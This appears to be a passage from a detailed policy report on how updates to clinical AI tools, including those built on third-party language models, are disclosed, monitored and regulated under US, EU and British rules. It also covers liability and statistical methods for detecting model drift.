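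HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists source attributes for decision support, such as the release date, any revision dates, the intended use, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to be able to see this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. A doctor who suspected that a tool had changed might therefore have found a revision date. But she had to suspect a change first, and she couldn't have learned from the date which patients were affected.

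ONC's final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, ends these requirements on 28 December 2026. It removes every source-attribute requirement for predictive tools and the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the rule also removes a requirement for annual review.

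ONC said it proposed cutting criteria from the certification programme because they covered well-established features, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. The first reason is weak for criteria that concern information about updates. Developers may well keep a page that displays source attributes because they have already built it, but it is useful only if somebody revises it whenever the tool changes, and developers often don't revise their documentation.

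Hospitals will now depend more on their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers of predictive tools to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, where it applies, FDA regulation. Suppliers are more likely to agree to give notice of updates and keep old versions available for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital.

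### What European law asks of makers and hospitals

The AI Act divides the duties to watch, report and inform between the provider, usually the maker, and the deployer, usually the hospital. These duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data, partly from hospitals, on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the law. The maker must write a monitoring plan that sets out how it will do this. Such monitoring is a better way to detect gradual decline than waiting for somebody to report an injury.

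Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the system's accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the maintenance the system needs, including software updates, and any changes to the system and its performance that the maker planned at the first assessment. A hospital should therefore know in advance that a tool may be retrained, but the instructions can't include the results of future retraining.

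Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions, monitor the system and pass relevant information to the maker. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

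None of these articles requires anyone to tell each clinician when a planned update arrives. The best argument for such a duty comes from Article 14, on oversight, which requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations. A doctor who doesn't know that her tool has begun to make errors on elderly patients doesn't understand its limitations, so a hospital that left her uninformed would arguably break the rules. But this is an interpretation, and a hospital could reply that it had assigned oversight to a committee that knew about the errors.

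Ferrario and Hatherley similarly think that the Act as a whole shows which changes makers must document, monitor or escalate, but is not detailed enough to determine what different users need to know about a permitted change.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies, and it defines an incident more broadly than the US defines a reportable event. Incidents include a deterioration in a device's performance and inadequate information from the maker. Makers must report serious incidents individually. They must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks.

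This trend reporting could catch a tool whose errors slowly became more common, but only if the maker knows how many errors there were. If a tool clears X-rays that nobody rereads, the maker won't hear about most missed cases, and the trend will look flat.

Makers must also send users a field safety notice when they correct a device to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. A doctor is therefore more likely to hear about an update that fixes a dangerous fault than about one that raises average accuracy and changes which of her patients the tool flags.

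### What British hospitals have to do

In Great Britain, the maker also has the main legal duty. The current surveillance rules cover devices placed on the market or put into service from 16 June 2025, according to the government's guidance, *Introduction and scope*. Under MHRA's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*, the maker must assess how significant each update is and consider whether it needs to apply for approval again.

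The NHS calls hospitals that use a tool "adopters". MHRA's *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption* says that organisations that only adopt a device have no duties under medical device law when it changes. But it also says that adopters in England and Wales must follow DCB0160, a clinical risk management standard. This may require them to reassess a tool's safety after a significant change to the tool or its surroundings. They should also tell the maker about changes within their organisation, such as a new group of patients.

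Under the guidance, hospitals should set up risk management and safety monitoring and make users aware of these processes. This comes close to requiring hospitals to notify clinicians when a tool changes, but a hospital could comply by telling doctors whom to contact about a suspected fault, without mentioning any change.

A companion guide, MHRA's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, is firmer about the hospital's role. It says adopters are responsible for assessing the impact of the maker's updates and should monitor tools continuously for drift. Few hospitals have the staff to do this well for every tool.

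The official *All adopters guidance* from the AI and Digital Regulations Service lists monitoring as required but reporting safety problems to the MHRA as best practice. A hospital could therefore detect a decline in a tool's performance, stop using it and tell only the maker. Other hospitals would then have to rely on the maker to warn them.

### Must anyone tell the clinician?

The table shows how each set of rules treats an update that needs no new approval and doesn't correct a safety problem.

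| Rules | What the hospital should learn | Is there a duty to tell the bedside clinician? |
|---|---|---|
| US device with a change control plan | Whatever the plan promises | Only if the plan includes one |
| US device, minor change outside a plan | Depends on the maker and the contract | No general duty |
| US decision support outside device law | Depends on the contract | No general duty |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Planned changes, through the instructions for use | None stated, but arguable from the rules on oversight |
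| British guidance | Enough to assess the effect of the change | None stated |

Under all of these rules, information about a tool may not reach the clinician who uses it. A maker can meet its duties by informing the hospital, and the hospital can often meet its own by passing the information to a safety officer or a committee.

### Liability when nobody told the clinician

In the stroke example, a registrar who didn't know about an update followed the tool's advice and the patient deteriorated. If the patient sued for negligence in Britain or the United States, they would generally have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and caused the harm.

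The registrar could argue that a reasonable doctor can't allow for a change that nobody mentioned. That argument is strong if the tool's advice looked plausible, but weak if the patient's symptoms clearly called for a transfer, because doctors are supposed to use their own judgement whatever the tool recommends. The hospital's position would be hardest to defend if the maker had sent a notice and nobody passed it on. The maker's position would be weakest if it had known that advice for elderly patients had changed and sent no notice.

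The MHRA warns in its monitoring guide that liability for harm related to healthcare technologies "has not been established", and that hospitals shouldn't assume the developer will bear all of it. It also mentions the risk of legal action under the Equality Act 2010, which could matter if an update made care worse for a protected group.

Two US Supreme Court decisions affect claims against American makers. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the court let a patient sue under state law over a pacemaker part that had gone on sale through the 510(k) route. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it blocked state-law claims over a balloon catheter that had full premarket approval. Neither case involved AI or an undisclosed update. But most authorised AI tools went on sale through the 510(k) route, so their makers probably couldn't use Riegel to block similar claims.

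American courts also often accept that the maker of a medical product has met its duty to warn if it warned the doctor, who can then inform the patient. This principle is hard to apply to software updates, because the maker may have sent its release notes to the hospital's IT department, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as warning the doctor.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can be liable for a defect that comes from an update under its control. The patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume either in some circumstances. If a tool became more accurate overall, its maker could argue that a change in its advice for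 one patient did not make it defective.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove in any of these systems. In the earlier example, an update raised accuracy from 90% to 92%. The new version was wrong about 80 patients, but the old version had also been wrong about 40 of them, so the update made no difference for half of the patients with a wrong result. The other 40 would still have to show that a notice would have changed the doctor's decision, and a banner saying only that results "may differ" might not have changed it.

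Finding out who made a mistake can also take an investigation. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who had a negative result from a heart scan analysis in 2019, then developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company reported the case as an injury but later concluded that a human analyst, not the software, had made the error.

To show that an update mattered, the patient's lawyers would need the data the tool received that day, the version that was running and a working copy of the previous version. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may not be long enough because patients often sue years after they were harmed.

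## Clinical tools built on another company's language model

The maker of an ordinary clinical model can keep a working copy of every version because it built them all, but a company that builds its tool on another company's language model often can't. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and once the supplier switches off a version, nobody else can run it.

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training a large one is very expensive, so many makers of clinical tools rent access to a general-purpose model, known as a foundation model, from a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The maker's software sends the model instructions and the patient's data, then shows the clinician the reply.

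If the supplier changes the model without notice, the tool's maker knows no more about the change than the doctor does. It has no release notes to pass on and no chance to test the new version alongside the old one before doctors rely on it.

Few regulated devices work this way so far. The Medical Futurist found none on the FDA's list in September 2026, and MedTech Dive also reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes UpDoc as using a language model to talk with the patient while a fixed protocol works underneath, so the reports may differ partly over what counts as regulated use of generative AI.

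More such devices are on the way. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up development and review but doesn't authorise their sale.

### What can change the tool's answers

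Several parts of such a tool can change its answers, and different organisations control them:

| Part | Who usually controls it | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Supplier | A new version recommends emergency care less often |
| Supplier's content rules | Supplier | The model stops answering questions about drug doses |
| Prompt (standing instructions) | Maker | A new line asks for more cautious advice |
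| Retrieved documents | Maker or hospital | A revised guideline replaces the old one |
| Guardrails (checks on inputs and outputs) | Maker | A filter blocks answers that name a drug |

The second row is easy to overlook. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies, output formatting and version control among the things a third-party model may influence. A maker could leave its own software unchanged and still find that the tool refuses questions it answered the day before.

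The makers of these tools also know little about how the underlying models work. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about a model's training data and design makes it hard to trace an error to its source.

A maker can narrow down the cause by saving the full prompt and the retrieved documents with each case, then sending exactly the same text to the model again. If the answers have changed, the cause lies with the supplier. If they haven't, the maker should check its own prompt, documents and filters. However, it is hard to tell whether the answers really have changed.

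### Telling a rule change from chance

A language model can give different replies to the same input even when the model has not changed, because the software picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Developers can reduce this randomness, but small differences in how the supplier's computers process a request can still alter the reply. Within one version, the probability of each answer stays the same, so a rule change here means a change in those probabilities.

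Suppose a triage tool, given the same written case of chest pain each time, recommends emergency care in 80% of runs and a routine appointment in the other 20%. After a suspected update, someone runs the case once and gets the routine appointment. This doesn't show that the tool changed, since the old version would have given the same answer one time in five.

Comparing one run of each version on many cases doesn't solve the problem either:

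| Case | Old version recommends emergency care | New version recommends emergency care | Two runs of the old version disagree | One run of each version disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear emergency | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Borderline, rule unchanged | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Borderline, rule changed | 80% | 60% | 32% | 44% |
| Advice reversed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Answers disagree more often on the borderline case whose rule stayed the same (50%) than on the one whose rule changed (44%). Anyone who tried to locate the update by counting changed answers between single runs would therefore pick the wrong case.

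Running each version at least twice on every case gives a measure of the background noise. If the old version recommends emergency care with probability p and the new one with probability q, two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the new version with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves:

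extra disagreement = (p − q)²

In the table's third row, two runs of the old version disagree 32% of the time and two runs of the new version disagree 48% of the time, an average of 40%. A run of the old version and a run of the new version disagree 44% of the time. A 20-point fall in the chance of an emergency recommendation therefore adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement (0.2² = 0.04), which is easy to miss.

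A better method is to run each case many times and estimate p and q directly. The formula used earlier for alerts gives about 82 runs of each version to detect a fall from 80% to 60% on one case, and about ten to detect a fall from 80% to 20%. This many runs is practical because rerunning a stored case is quick compared with waiting for new patients.

Testing many cases brings false alarms. With 200 cases and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about ten would seem to have changed even if none had. The maker can then rerun just those ten with fresh samples, and on average fewer than one will seem changed again.

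All this requires runs from the old version. The maker has to collect them in advance, because the old version may be gone by the time the maker suspects an update. Innolitics says it proposed a way to do this in October 2024, when it asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a supplier changing a model unexpectedly.

Fixed cases suit a nightly test because they remove the variation between patients. Suppose a set contains 100 clear emergencies, 60 clearly minor cases and 40 borderline ones for which the tool recommends emergency care about half the time. It would recommend emergency care about 120 times a night, and chance would move that total by about three. With 200 new patients each night and the same average, chance would move it by about seven, so a drop of ten would stand out only with the fixed set.

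The test cases can also lose their value if the supplier trains on the cases customers submit, because a new version may then do well on those cases without being better on other patients. A maker therefore needs to know what the supplier does with its data, and should keep some cases back.

### What happened to ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known study of how a supplier's language models change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

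Critics, notably Narayanan and Kapoor in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), replied that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. The test ran the whole reply as code, so the marks alone made the code fail. The first edition of the study had also tested only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would appear to get much worse even if it had never been able to tell primes from other numbers.

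The criticism is right about the model's ability but matters less for a medical device. If a hospital's software looks for the word "urgent" on the first line of a reply, and a new version of the model puts a heading there, the alert disappears and the patient doesn't benefit, even if the model's advice was still correct. A maker should therefore record, for each test case, both whether the advice was right and whether the software could read it.

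The study also included questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's accuracy on them fell by only about four percentage points, but about one answer in eight changed. Some of those changes may have been random.

### Newer models on clinical tasks

More recent comparisons mostly measure how much better each new model is. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's own models on 5,000 health conversations. Another OpenAI model graded the replies against criteria written by 262 doctors. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o scored 32% and the newer o3 scored 60%.

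The gains are large, even allowing for the supplier having run the test. They suggest that a maker loses a real benefit by staying on an old model for years. A maker moving from GPT-4o to o3 would still have to check its own cases for new errors, as with any update.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A maker can prevent some unexpected changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a specific dated model instead of the newest one. Only five of the nine suppliers in Abraham and Bucknall's count documented a way to do this.

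Pinning a tool to one version of a model postpones a change but doesn't prevent it, because suppliers retire old models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That August, it announced that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, in October. A toolmaker that had pinned the model on its release day could have used it for about 16 months.

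Sixty days is little time to replace the language model in a medical device. The maker has to choose a new model, adjust the prompt, rerun its test cases, run the new model in shadow mode and warn hospitals. If the change needs a new 510(k), the FDA aims to finish its part of the review in 90 days. A predetermined change control plan that covers replacing the model would avoid that wait, though the FDA may not accept a plan that broad.

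The supplier's contract may also let it raise prices, restrict healthcare uses or cut off access after a change in law or policy. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) tells investors to check for these terms and whether the tool's maker has a fallback.

The surest protection is for the maker to download a model's weights and run the model itself, because then nobody else can change or retire it. The maker gives up the supplier's newest models and has to pay to run the model, but this may be worthwhile for a tool whose errors could kill someone.

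### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA raised the problem of supplier changes in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper contains 26 questions. The agency states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

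The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. One is how independently the tool acts:

1. It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It directs the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if somebody relied on it. In the FDA examples that Innolitics reproduces, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin is high risk, although both are only information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection without a doctor ranks as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

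How directive an output is depends on its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a firm recommendation less directive. Tools for patients may rank higher because patients are less able to spot an error. The FDA would count sending too many people to hospital as a harm, as well as sending too few.

A supplier's update could move a tool along the first axis without the maker's knowledge. If the tool's response to chest pain changes from a statement that it has many causes to an instruction to call an ambulance, the tool has gone from informing the patient to directing them. The maker's description of the product would not change.

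### Testing a device like a doctor

No maker can test its tool on every question a user might type. The FDA's answer is a two-stage "competency-based" assessment that would be modelled on how doctors qualify, since examiners don't test doctors on every possible patient either.

The first is benchmarking, in which the maker tests the tool on large sets of cases. The FDA lists ten elements to choose from: three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on how well performance holds up across conditions and patient groups, and one on tools that carry out multi-step tasks. One element covers repeated runs and rewordings of the same question, so the FDA already expects some makers to measure random variation.

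The second stage is clinical confirmation. The options, from least to most demanding, are testing on past patient data, a shadow run, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

The maker would test the finished device, not just the foundation model, so a supplier's good benchmark scores wouldn't be enough. This is sensible because the prompt and the retrieved documents can change the answers as much as the model does.

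The FDA would accept a language model as a grader of a tool's answers if it were independent and qualified. But the grader can change too. If its supplier updates it, a tool's score may rise or fall even though the tool hasn't changed. Regrading a stored set of old answers would reveal this, since any change in their scores must come from the grader.

### Watching the supplier's model

The FDA suggests monitoring devices after they go on sale by repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and looking for drift. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks which contract terms and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to updates made by the model's developer.

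The FDA also proposes a voluntary "master file", in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. The file could include the model's known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the supplier's permission. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

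Suppliers may not bother, since the FDA itself acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A confidential file would also not directly help a doctor, and a commitment to notify would help her only if the maker passed the notice on. A contract between supplier and maker could achieve much the same without the FDA, but a small maker may have too little bargaining power to get one.

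### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Suppose a maker tests a tool on 3,000 cases and finds no dangerous errors. The true error rate is then probably below 0.1%. If the maker finds none in only 300 cases, the rate could be as high as 1%. Over 10,000 consultations in the first month, a 1% rate would mean 100 dangerous errors, compared with ten at 0.1%.

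If clinicians reviewed 500 of those consultations, they could expect to find about five errors at the higher rate, so they would almost certainly discover the problem within the month. But patients would have been harmed in that month as a result of the smaller test. The trade-off also depends on somebody doing the review and being able to withdraw the tool.

Innolitics argues strongly for the change because a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The firm has an interest, since it helps companies get such devices authorised and has lobbied for this idea since 2024. Model retirement dates still support its argument, because a long study quickly loses value when the supplier may withdraw the model after 16 months.

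Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will rely on data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about a device. The agency has said that such data could settle some of them, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to use the data this way. Lenz adds that current quality rules require makers to retest a released device when its design changes, whereas a generative tool may drift without any distinct change.

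### Responses to the paper

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, gives one industry view in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise classify similar tools differently. It also fears that, with sharp boundaries, a small difference in how a tool is described could lead to much heavier requirements, and companies would design their products to avoid them. It opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default.

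The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer makers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and report where the tool is unreliable. This would help with updates too, because a replay showing that a new model was worse at recognising emergencies would be far more useful to a doctor than a lower competency score.

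Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. She thinks it is harder to specify what a tool with variable outputs should do. The maker has to do this before anyone can decide what counts as passing, and the FDA doesn't discuss it.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do under existing law. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit current processes and that only the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says the approach as a whole would almost certainly need new legislation. It also notes that the discussion paper doesn't mention the FDA's earlier distinction between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms. That distinction fits these tools badly, because a maker can lock everything it controls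 while its supplier changes the language model.

### After the comment period

Before comments closed on 19 October 2026, Rick Abramson, the head of the FDA's digital health centre, said that the goal was "formal policy guidance" on generative AI in general and on narrower topics. In early November, Reuter's article still described the FDA as planning to develop a policy on generative AI. Covington warns that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

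Congress may act separately. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft from Senator Bill Cassidy, open for comment until 1 December, that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Faster reviews would help a maker whose supplier had given it 60 days to replace a model, but the maker would still have to test for unannounced changes.
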